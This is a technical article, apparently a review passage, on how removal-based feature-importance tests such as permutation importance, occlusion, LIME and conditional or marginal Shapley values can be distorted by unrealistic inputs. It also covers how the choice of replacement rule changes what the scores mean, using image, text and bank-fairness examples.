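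Suppose a random forest is trained to predict an outcome that equals feature 1, and feature 2 is nearly a copy of feature 1. Shuffling feature 2 can produce a case where feature 1 is 0.1 and feature 2 is 0.9. No training case is close to this one, so in each tree it falls in a leaf with distant training cases. Trees that split mainly on feature 1 group it with cases near 0.1 and correctly predict about 0.1, while trees that split mainly on feature 2 group it with cases near 0.9 and predict about 0.9. The forest averages these predictions, so changing feature 2 changes its output even though the outcome doesn't depend on feature 2.

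In the ten-feature formula, features 1 and 2 both affect the outcome, and their scores rise together. When feature 1 goes up by 1, feature 2 tends to go up by about 0.9, so the outcome goes up by about 1.9. A split on either one therefore separates high outcomes from low ones better than a split on feature 3, so the trees split on the pair more often and follow its effect more closely.

Neural networks trained from different random starting weights can give very similar predictions on realistic cases but widely different ones on unrealistic cases. Shuffling a feature's values creates unrealistic cases, and errors on them raise the loss whether the predictions are too high or too low.

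Not every neural network overrates correlated features. When Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation, the forest overrated the correlated pair but the network did not. Their network's mean squared error on new cases was about 0.01, the lowest the noise in the formula allows, while the forest's was 0.12. A network that has learned a straight line almost perfectly will probably continue it outside the data, which may explain why the rerun differed from the original.

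Their results on Boston house prices are harder to interpret. For the neural network, the score for highway access was about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with their first restricted method, and they call the higher score inflated. But even for a model that makes no errors, conditional replacement cuts the score of feature 1 in the ten-feature formula to about a fifth. The difference between the scores from two removal rules therefore can't measure distortion by itself.

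Restricted shuffling doesn't always prevent extrapolation either. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that when a method matches cases on many features, the groups must be wide to contain enough cases, and shuffling within a wide group can still produce cases far from the data.

### Black patches in photographs

Jain and colleagues studied the same problem in image classifiers, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They divided each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and removed patches at random, most prominent first, or least prominent first. They compared two classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture and can't run with patches missing, so they painted the removed patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which can run without the missing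 patches, so they left those patches out of the input.

When some patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed. The transformer either kept the label "flatworm" or chose a reasonable alternative, such as "sea slug".

The same drift appeared across the whole collection. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are about equally common, so a classifier's predictions should be spread roughly evenly over them. With half of each picture blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions piled up on a few labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". To measure the spread, Jain and colleagues used the entropy

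$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of pictures that receive label $c$. It is highest when every label is equally common. It fell severely for ResNet-50 and stayed high for the transformer.

When black squares cover half of a photograph of a dog, a classifier's prediction can drift toward "crossword". The squares explain this better than the lost information does, because a grid of black squares looks like a crossword and nothing in the visible half of the photograph does.

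ResNet-50's labels also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least prominent patches first. For the pictures whose labels changed, they measured how closely the new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to its original ones, whereas the transformer's remained related.

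Changing the details of the test made little difference to the bias. Three other convolutional networks showed it, and so did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The original ResNet-50 also showed it when the patches were filled with the average colour, a random colour or random noise. The bias was weaker with very large patches and with blurring, which doesn't fully remove a patch.

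Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a tester might want to do in practice. They had the classifiers list the objects in 21,634 photographs from another collection, MS-COCO, and removed the people to see whether the rest of each list changed. The ResNet's lists of other objects changed more than the transformer's. A tester who used only the ResNet could easily conclude that it had been using people to recognise the other objects.

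### When real and random explanations look alike

Distortion on this scale can make an explanation useless. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two sets of top-scoring patches, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

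which is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two random sets of 20 patches from a grid of 196 would share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05. The agreement between LIME's explanations was almost as low as the agreement between random ones, although the network and the photographs had not changed.

They also tested the explanations by removing the top-scoring patches, which should quickly change the labels if an explanation is good. For each classifier they compared four explanations:

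- one generated from the classifier itself
- one from a classifier of the same design, trained from a different random start
- one from the other kind of classifier
- one that ranked the patches at random

On ResNet-50, labels changed at about the same rate whether patches were removed according to explanations from the transformer, its twin or the ResNet, or according to random ones. Black patches changed the labels wherever they fell, so the test couldn't have distinguished a good explanation from a random one, and the result doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was as bad as random. On the transformer, labels changed fastest with its own explanations, followed by its twin's, while few changed with the ResNet's or the random ones. The test could also distinguish between explanations on a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with half their patches missing.

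### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer first cuts a picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token, that includes a code for the patch's position. To remove part of the picture, the tester then deletes the tokens for that part. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes, so the transformer still has information about where their patches were in the picture.

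The remaining tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, in which each token collects information from the others. In simplified form, the new content of patch $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $S$ is the set of patches present, $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$, and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 however many patches are present. A black patch would still be in both sums and could affect the result, but a dropped patch is in neither. If the region under test cuts across the grid, Jain and colleagues drop every patch that it touches.

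Some of the transformer's advantage comes from its design or training rather than from dropping patches. It already showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, and dropping them instead reduced the bias further. With dropped patches, its LIME explanations were necessarily identical for all eight colours, because dropping a patch doesn't use a colour.

Retraining provides better evidence. When Jain and colleagues trained the transformer on pictures with half the patches dropped, the retrained model handled missing patches in almost the same way as the original. This suggests that the original could already handle missing patches, even though it had always received all 196 in training.

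Dropping patches may work less well outside ImageNet. On the medical images used by Sridhar and colleagues, using a vision transformer's built-in ability to ignore missing patches worked little or no better than filling them with black.

Convolutional networks can also learn to handle blank patches. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with a newer procedure that altered the training pictures in more elaborate ways. When pieces of the picture were replaced with the average colour, the standard version's confidence in the correct class fell quickly, while the newer version still predicted that class confidently with most of the picture covered. A tester therefore can't predict how serious the distortion will be from the architecture alone.

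### Text and language models

Language models have the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B by replacing words in medical exam questions with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". This shifted how often the model chose each answer by about as much as black patches had shifted the labels of medical images, though some of that shift may be a reasonable response to losing the words.

Results from Hase and colleagues suggest how large the distortion can be in text. They searched for the words whose removal would most reduce the confidence of BERT, an earlier language model, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. With a random search, confidence fell by an average of 56 points in the ordinary model and 32 points in a version trained on incomplete texts. Because these are two different models, the 24-point difference isn't a clean measure of the distortion, but it does suggest that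 a good part of those words' apparent importance came from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with incomplete texts.

Simple replacements are still in use. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a way to find the most influential parts of a language model's input, replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace and measures how far accuracy and confidence fall. The comparison replaces the same number of tokens for every method, so the model's general sensitivity to gaps shouldn't favour any of them. But a method could still score well by selecting words whose removal leaves the most unnatural sentence.

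*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) changes one token slightly instead of removing it and measures how far the distribution of answers moves relative to the size of the change. It compares distributions because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester who compares only one answer from before the change with one from after may mistake this variation for an effect, so it makes sense to run the unaltered prompt several times first. However, the method measures sensitivity to small changes, and a model's answers may stay the same when a word is changed slightly yet depend heavily on the word being there.

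### The case for accepting odd behaviour

Some researchers would object to calling any of this a distortion. ResNet-50 labels half-covered flatworms as crossword puzzles, and no second model is involved. Hase and colleagues made this point about single trained models, then gave their own reasons for avoiding unfamiliar inputs. A forest whose output changes when feature 2 changes does use feature 2, whatever formula produced the data. On this view, the high score for feature 2 is correct, and the forest has learned the wrong formula.

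Deployed systems also receive incomplete inputs, since applicants leave boxes blank and a camera may have dirt on its lens. If a bank's software records a blank age as zero, its classifier's response to an age of zero affects real applicants. Some of the brain scans that Sridhar and colleagues used already contained black patches before any features were removed. A hospital would want to know that further patches can make the network miss a visible tumour.

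A removal test may show that a black square over a dog's face changes the label. That result is accurate about how the model responds to the altered image, but the tester usually wants to conclude that the classifier had been using the face. This conclusion doesn't follow if a black square anywhere in the image would have changed the label.

To separate the two explanations, let $x'$ be the altered input and $g(x_S)$ the output that the model should give when it has only the features in $S$. Then

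$$f(x) - f(x') = \underbrace{f(x) - g(x_S)}_{\text{loss of information}} + \underbrace{g(x_S) - f(x')}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

The tester measures the left-hand side. The two terms on the right depend on the choice of $g$, which the trained model doesn't determine. $g$ can come from conditional replacement or from training on inputs with random gaps, but someone who rejects both can deny that the second term means anything.

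*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) concludes instead that altered inputs and retrained models both differ from the system in actual use and can give misleading comparisons. But a tester doesn't have to choose between using $g$ and giving up removal tests, because several controls can show whether distortion is a likely explanation for a result without calculating the exact amount of distortion.

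### Removing something else of the same size

One control is to remove something that shouldn't matter. If covering an empty patch of sky changes the label from "pomeranian", a similar change after covering the dog's face is weak evidence that the face matters. With tabular data, the tester can add a column of random numbers before training and shuffle it after training. A model can pick up chance patterns in random numbers, so the column's importance score shows how high an irrelevant feature can score.

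This control works only if the tester knows which parts of the image are irrelevant, and a classifier may use the background. The new label can help show what the classifier is responding to after part of the image is covered. In Zeiler and Fergus's test, the label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", which suggests that the classifier was responding to something in the picture. A change to "crossword puzzle" would have suggested that it was responding to the covering itself.

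A tester can remove random regions without deciding what is irrelevant. Suppose covering the face lowers the probability of "pomeranian" by 60 points, and covering a random region of the same size and shape lowers it by 20 on average. If the distortion is the same everywhere, subtracting the two effects cancels it, and the remaining 40 points reflect the extra information in the face compared with an average region. If the face has a larger effect than each of 99 random regions, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%.

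Random regions used for comparison need the same shape as the region under test, because scattered pixels and solid blocks affect a network differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) addresses this by masking a random selection of the pixels that an importance map ranks highest. The effect can be compared with that of masking the same number of random pixels from the whole picture. Both leave scattered holes, so a larger effect from masking the highly ranked pixels suggests that they contain useful information. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the holes are closer together when the pixels come only from the highly ranked area.

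Comparing the result with the removal of random regions of the same size rules out a general reaction to gaps, but the classifier may still react differently depending on where the gap is. A black square in the middle of a face might look like a mask or a camera, while the same square in the sky doesn't resemble any particular object.

### Changing the filling and the order of removal

Repeating the test with several baselines shows whether the result depends on one particular colour or value. When Jain and colleagues tried eight colours, the patches identified as important changed almost completely with the colour. Agreement between baselines is less conclusive than disagreement, because they may all share a fault, such as the sharp edges that solid squares have whatever their colour.

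Blücher and colleagues measured how much each choice in a removal test affects the result. They removed random pieces of a picture and averaged the probability of the original class over all amounts of removal. A low average means that the probability drops quickly even when the removals are random. The type of filling used for the removed pieces affected this average most, with a typical spread of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread was 0.07 for the number of pieces, 0.06 for the model and 0.04 for the shape of the pieces.

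Pieces borrowed from random training pictures gave low scores, even though each piece was natural on its own. Blücher and colleagues think the scores were low because the borrowed pieces contradicted the rest of the picture. Fillings from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, gave the highest scores. These scores are unlikely to be due only to the generator restoring what was missing, which was the problem with Chang and colleagues' generated fillings, because in a vision transformer, diffusion fillings had much the same effect as dropping the patches, which restores nothing.

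These choices also affect tests of explanations. If an explanation is good, the probability should fall quickly when a tester removes the highest-ranked pieces first, and slowly when the tester starts with the lowest-ranked. The table shows how three methods ranked. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer.

| Filling | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
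|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training picture | Highest-ranked | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient |
| Random training picture | Lowest-ranked | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Highest-ranked | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Lowest-ranked | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient |

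Blücher and colleagues compared attribution methods across 40 combinations of model, number of pieces and way of filling in the removed pieces. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the highest-ranked pieces first, and 23 when they removed the lowest-ranked first. Integrated gradients came either first or last, depending on the set-up. Someone promoting a new method could choose whichever combination favoured it.

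Their solution uses both orders. Let $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ be the average probabilities when the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pieces go first, and $A_{\text{random}}$ the average for random removal. Adding the two improvements over random gives

$$(A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{high}}) + (A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{random}}) = A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{high}}.$$

The random score cancels, along with any distortion that is the same for every order of removal. A random explanation scores zero on average. This reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were mostly about the weaker methods. Agreement between set-ups doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, but it makes it much harder to get a favourable result by choosing the values that replace the removed features.

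### Measuring the distance from real data

A tester can also check directly whether the altered inputs lie far from the training data. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, do this for random forests. Since a tree's prediction comes only from the training cases in the same leaf, they measure how far an altered case lies from those cases. For a forest of $t$ trees, the average distance is

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \sum_{z \in L_i(x)} d(x, z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} |L_i(x)|},$$

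where $L_i(x)$ is the set of training cases that share a leaf with $x$ in tree $i$, and $d$ is the distance between two cases.

Even harmless shuffling moves cases some distance, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training for comparison. They shuffle the feature under test and the random column separately, which gives two distances for each case. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly swap the two distances at random within each case and recalculate the average difference. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this average is more extreme than the real one.

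On 500 simulated cases with eight features, the test gave p-values around 0.0001 for two features with a correlation of 0.75, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Such features are uncorrelated, but each nearly determines the other, so checking only correlations would have missed the problem.

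In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features least important, while conditional shuffling ranked them most important. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as the true one. All eight features have equal weight in the formula, so both rankings are misleading about how it responds to its inputs.

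The test works less well on tables with many features, because all distances become similar. In tables of 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Gene data can have thousands of features for about a hundred patients. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few summary features, but the scores then describe the summaries rather than individual genes.

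Extrapolation is unlikely to explain a high score when the inputs are close to the data. Even when they are far away, it is only a possible explanation. The linear model in the ten-feature simulation made predictions for cases far from the data, and its scores still matched the formula exactly.

An even simpler check is to plot the model's predictions before and after shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for their linear regression on house prices, and the shuffled predictions had a long tail of absurd values. But a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside the range it was trained on. The plot would therefore show no absurd values for the forest in the ten-feature simulation, even though the forest was the model that gave the correlated pair too much importance.

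## Whether a feature the model never reads should count

Removal tests can give different answers even when they create no impossible inputs. Suppose a bank records a protected attribute $A$ and a postcode $Z$ for each applicant. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree for 90% of applicants. The bank's model approves everyone with $Z = 1$ and refuses everyone else, so $f(A, Z) = Z$ and the model never reads $A$. All four combinations of $A$ and $Z$ occur among real applicants, so replacing a value can't create an impossible one, but marginal and conditional replacement still give different answers about whether $A$ contributed to a decision.

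### One decision, two sets of scores

To calculate the Shapley values for an approved applicant with $A = Z = 1$, the tester needs the output $F$ for every set of kept features.

| Features kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $Z$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ and $Z$ | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the tester keeps $A$ alone. Marginal replacement then draws postcodes from all applicants, half of whom have $Z = 1$. Conditional replacement draws them from people with $A = 1$, 90% of whom have $Z = 1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives, for marginal replacement,

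$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0.5,$$

and for conditional replacement,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.2, \qquad \phi_Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\big] = 0.3.$$

All of $A$'s credit comes from the order in which it is added first, when it helps to predict the postcode. Leave-one-out would give $A$ zero under either rule, because removing $A$ changes nothing when the postcode is present.

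If $A$ and $Z$ always agreed, keeping $A$ alone would give 1 under conditional replacement, and each feature would score 0.25. Janzing and colleagues use this case as a counterexample, with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and two binary features that are always equal. The model ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ still scores 0.25. They conclude that a nonzero conditional score doesn't show that a model depends on a feature, which is one of their reasons for preferring marginal replacement.

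The result is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a feature which never changes the total gets nothing, because the guarantee applies to $F$, which the tester constructed, and keeping $A$ changes the value of $F$. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi therefore proposed a stricter axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature whose value never affects $f$. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, also state their axioms in terms of the model's behaviour. A new axiom can't settle the dispute, though, because Frye and colleagues care about the information in a feature, not which column the model reads, and would reject it.

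### What the score of 0.2 measures

When only $A$ is kept, conditional replacement returns the approval rate among people who share the applicant's value of $A$, which is 90% for $A = 1$ and 10% for $A = 0$. This 80-point gap could be a serious problem for the bank, but the marginal score is zero and does not reflect it.

However, 0.2 isn't a clear way to report the gap. It is half the difference between 90% and the overall rate of 50%, halved by averaging over two orders. The score can also look odd for an individual. An applicant with $A = 1$ and $Z = 0$ is refused, yet conditional replacement gives $A$ a score of $+0.2$ and the postcode $-0.7$. This is correct as a statement about information, since most people with $A = 1$ are approved, but the applicant's own $A$ had no effect on the decision.

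The conditional score is also a weak guide to which column the model reads. Suppose the model gives weight $w$ to the attribute and the rest to the postcode, so that $f = wA + (1 - w)Z$. For the applicant with $A = Z = 1$, the score for $A$ is $0.5w$ under marginal replacement and $0.2 + 0.1w$ under conditional replacement. As the model goes from reading only the postcode to reading only the attribute, the marginal score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the conditional score rises only from 0.2 to 0.3. The tester has to estimate the conditional distribution, and a modest error in that estimate could hide the difference of 0.1.

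### Three accuracies for one model

Now suppose the bank's past decisions followed $A$ exactly and a second model outputs $A$, so the model reproduces every past decision. Three ways of removing $A$ lower its accuracy by different amounts.

| Removal of $A$ | Accuracy | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it among all applicants | 50% | How much does this model rely on the entries in column $A$? |
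| Redraw it given $Z$ | 82% | How much does this model gain from what $A$ reveals beyond the postcode? |
| Retrain on $Z$ alone | 90% | How well could the bank reproduce its decisions without collecting $A$? |

The model reads only $A$, so shuffling $A$ reduces its accuracy to chance. When the tester instead redraws $A$ among people with the same postcode, the real value and the new one each match the postcode with probability 0.9. The two values agree when both match the postcode or neither does, so they agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A retrained model always predicts $Z$ and is right for 90% of applicants.

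Redrawing and retraining leave the same information available, but redrawing produces a random guess while retraining produces the best guess. If the retrained model outputs probabilities and the loss is squared error, the loss is 0.18 after redrawing and 0.09 after retraining, the same factor of two as in the ten-feature formula. If $A$ and $Z$ always agreed, like age and year of birth, the three accuracies would be 50%, 100% and 100%.

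Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, work out what each kind of test reveals about the data. They imagine a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may want to know whether one is associated with the disease, whether it is needed for the best possible prediction, or whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it. The doctor needs a different score for each question.

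They prove that if redrawing a feature from its distribution given all the others changes the expected loss, the feature carries information about the outcome that the others lack. This holds even for a poor model. Shuffling a feature can change the expected loss even when the feature carries no such information. In their counterexample, two features are identical, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model outputs $x_1 - x_2$, so its prediction is always zero. Its expected squared error is 1, and shuffling the first feature raises the error to 3, although that feature is useless for predicting the outcome.

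Something similar happened when they trained a linear model on simulated data. Two nearly identical features had no connection with the outcome, but the model had learned the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which cancelled until shuffling made the features differ. The shuffling result correctly showed that the model read both features, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a finding about the outcome.

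### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither removal rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. They support this with three studies of linear models.

The first used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model had four features: age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Chen and colleagues left body mass index (BMI) out of the model but scored it along with those four. Marginal replacement gave BMI no importance. Conditional replacement gave it some, because BMI correlates with the features in the model, and lowered the scores of those features. The researchers suggest that conditional replacement could help detect bias from a sensitive feature that a model's makers have excluded, but acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find features that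 substitute for the excluded one.

In the second study, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They take this as evidence that marginal scores are more useful to someone who wants a loan.

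The design of the test guaranteed this result. In a logistic regression the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so each marginal score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average, which is exactly how far the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average. No other ranking could have done better on any data. The study also doesn't show that the scores would help real applicants, who can't change their age to the average.

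The third study used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, with a simulated response to a drug. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because a relevant gene that the Lasso had dropped could still receive a score through its correlation with genes the Lasso had kept.

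This is a fairer test, since neither ranking was bound to win. Conditional replacement also gives credit to irrelevant genes that correlate with relevant ones, which could have cancelled the benefit. But in a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which tends to spread weight across correlated genes, and found that marginal scores then worked about as well as conditional scores had for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A biologist who wants correlated genes to share credit can therefore change the model instead of using conditional replacement.

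### How far the purpose settles the choice

The purpose matters in the bank example. An applicant who asks whether a different entry for $A$ would have changed the decision needs the marginal answer, which is no. A regulator who asks whether decisions reveal $A$ needs to know that approval rates are 90% and 10%. These answers don't conflict, and giving them different names resolves much of the dispute.

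However, the purpose doesn't always determine which of the two rules to use. The regulator can answer their question directly from the approval rates, without Shapley values. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the loan result was inevitable and the gene result had an easier alternative. Their conclusion rests less on the three studies than on the argument that people ask different questions.

They also hope to avoid the choice by describing the data in terms of independent factors, for which both rules agree. In the bank example, the tester would still have to choose between two sets of independent factors that both fit every decision. Let $M$ be 1 if an applicant's attribute and postcode match and 0 if they don't. $M$ is independent of $Z$ and of $A$ individually. If the tester describes applicants by $Z$ and $M$, the postcode gets the whole 0.5 and the protected attribute doesn't appear.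 If the tester uses $A$ and $M$, $A$ gets 0.45 and $M$ gets 0.05 for the same decision.

### Objections to dividing the credit

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find neither rule satisfactory. Marginal replacement relies on unrealistic inputs, while conditional replacement requires extra modelling and makes the scores depend on which columns the tester lists.

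To see the second problem, suppose that the bank's table also contains a sales district that always matches the postcode. The model and its decisions stay the same. Under conditional replacement, $A$ earns its 0.4 only if it arrives before both the postcode and the district, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score falls from 0.2 to 0.13. With $k$ columns that all carry the postcode, the score is

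$$\phi_A = \frac{0.4}{k + 1}.$$

Nine such columns would reduce it to 0.04. A bank could make its protected attribute look unimportant by adding duplicates to the table. Under marginal replacement, copies that the model ignores make no difference.

This is a serious objection to conditional Shapley values, but the problem is how they divide the credit. Conditional replacement also produces the approval rates of 90% and 10%, which stay the same however many duplicates the table contains.

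Kumar and colleagues raise other objections that apply to both rules. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features valued at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the first value raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. Equal shares make sense as an account of removal, since setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, but they don't show which change would have the largest effect.

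Shapley values can also mislead someone who wants a better score. Suppose a model has one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs $2 - (x - 1)^2$. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and the feature gets credit for all of it. They might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but any change would lower their score.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which the feature that decides the output scores zero. Their model has two binary features:

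| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, which is 1. Under one definition, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Only the first feature is relevant by this definition. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and keeping only the second feature gives an average of 1.25. Adding the first feature before the second therefore raises the average from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25.

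The features in this example are independent, so choosing the other removal rule wouldn't help. A defender can fairly reply that Shapley values divide up the distance from the average and were never meant to identify guarantees, but anyone who says this accepts that a score of zero can't establish that a feature played no part. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP measures and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

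### Correlation treated as causation

Researchers still defend each rule. *shapr* supplies software for conditional Shapley values in R and Python (2025), while Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that conditional replacement is unsound whenever features correlate. For a linear model with two standardised features, of which it uses only the second, the conditional score of the unused one is

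$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\beta_2$ is the weight of the second feature. The bank example fits this formula once 0 and 1 are recoded as −1 and 1. The correlation is then 0.8 and the postcode's weight is 0.5, so $A$ scores $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, as before.

Rozenfeld shows that the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions. If the protected attribute influences where people live, it comes first and gets 0.4, leaving 0.1 for the postcode. If the postcode influences the attribute, the postcode gets the whole 0.5. The averages are 0.2 for the attribute and 0.3 for the postcode. Rozenfeld concludes that the rule adds causal links based only on correlations.

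The arithmetic is right, and the criticism applies to anyone who reads 0.2 as the effect of $A$ on the decision. But the conclusion doesn't follow for someone who reads 0.2 as a measure of information. They make no causal claim, because predicting a person's postcode from their attribute requires only a correlation.

Splitting the score into two stories is useful when one of them is impossible. If $A$ is race, a postcode can't determine it, so only the first story remains. *Asymmetric Shapley values* builds on this idea by averaging only over orders that place causes before their effects, which would give $A$ a score of 0.4. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' heavy dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation, while Rozenfeld considers the ability to include such knowledge one of the main strengths of Shapley values.

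Rozenfeld also describes the unusual inputs that marginal replacement creates as a mostly practical problem. That is reasonable where the data are merely sparse, but not where the inputs combine values that can never occur together.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several properties. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The table applies them to the bank's two models, assuming that past decisions followed $A$ exactly. The last column shows what happens to the second model if $A$ and $Z$ always agree.

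| Sense | $A$ is irrelevant if | Model outputs $Z$ | Model outputs $A$ | Model outputs $A$, always equal to $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing only the entry for $A$ never changes the output | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Marginal statistical | The output is independent of $A$ | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional statistical | The output is independent of $A$ among people with the same $Z$ | Irrelevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
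| Risk-based | The best model without $A$ predicts past decisions equally well | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | Changing a person's $A$ would not change their output | Depends on whether $A$ affects where people live | Relevant | Relevant |

A feature is irrelevant in the marginal statistical sense if knowing its value alone gives no information about the output. "Marginal" has a different meaning in "marginal replacement", which tests whether a feature is irrelevant in the functional sense.

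Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional senses coincide when the outcome is an exact, smooth enough function of the features and no feature can be worked out from the others. The last column violates the second condition. In their example, a model averages two identical features, so it reads both, but each is irrelevant once the other is known.

The risk-based sense also depends on what kinds of model are allowed. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2$ and the table has columns for both $x_1$ and $x_1^2$. The second column adds no information, but a linear model needs it because it can't square the first. Retraining without the second column would therefore greatly increase the error of linear models, but not of models flexible enough to learn the square.

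Shapley values don't reliably test for any of the statistical or risk-based senses. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_3$ is available, but its Shapley value still includes what it adds to subsets that lack $X_3$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that such scores are unsuitable for selecting features because they reach zero only for a feature that is independent of the outcome and of all other features. The objection slightly overstates the problem, since two features that correlate only with each other would both score zero. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that for studying a population, Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and "have little to offer beyond" it.

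Raskutti and colleagues also show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different senses of irrelevance. Demographic parity, which means equal approval rates across groups, requires a protected attribute to be irrelevant in the marginal statistical sense, while counterfactual fairness requires it to be causally irrelevant. The bank's first model never reads $A$, so it passes any test of functional irrelevance, but its approval rates of 90% and 10% are far from demographic parity.

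## Testing for direct use of a protected attribute

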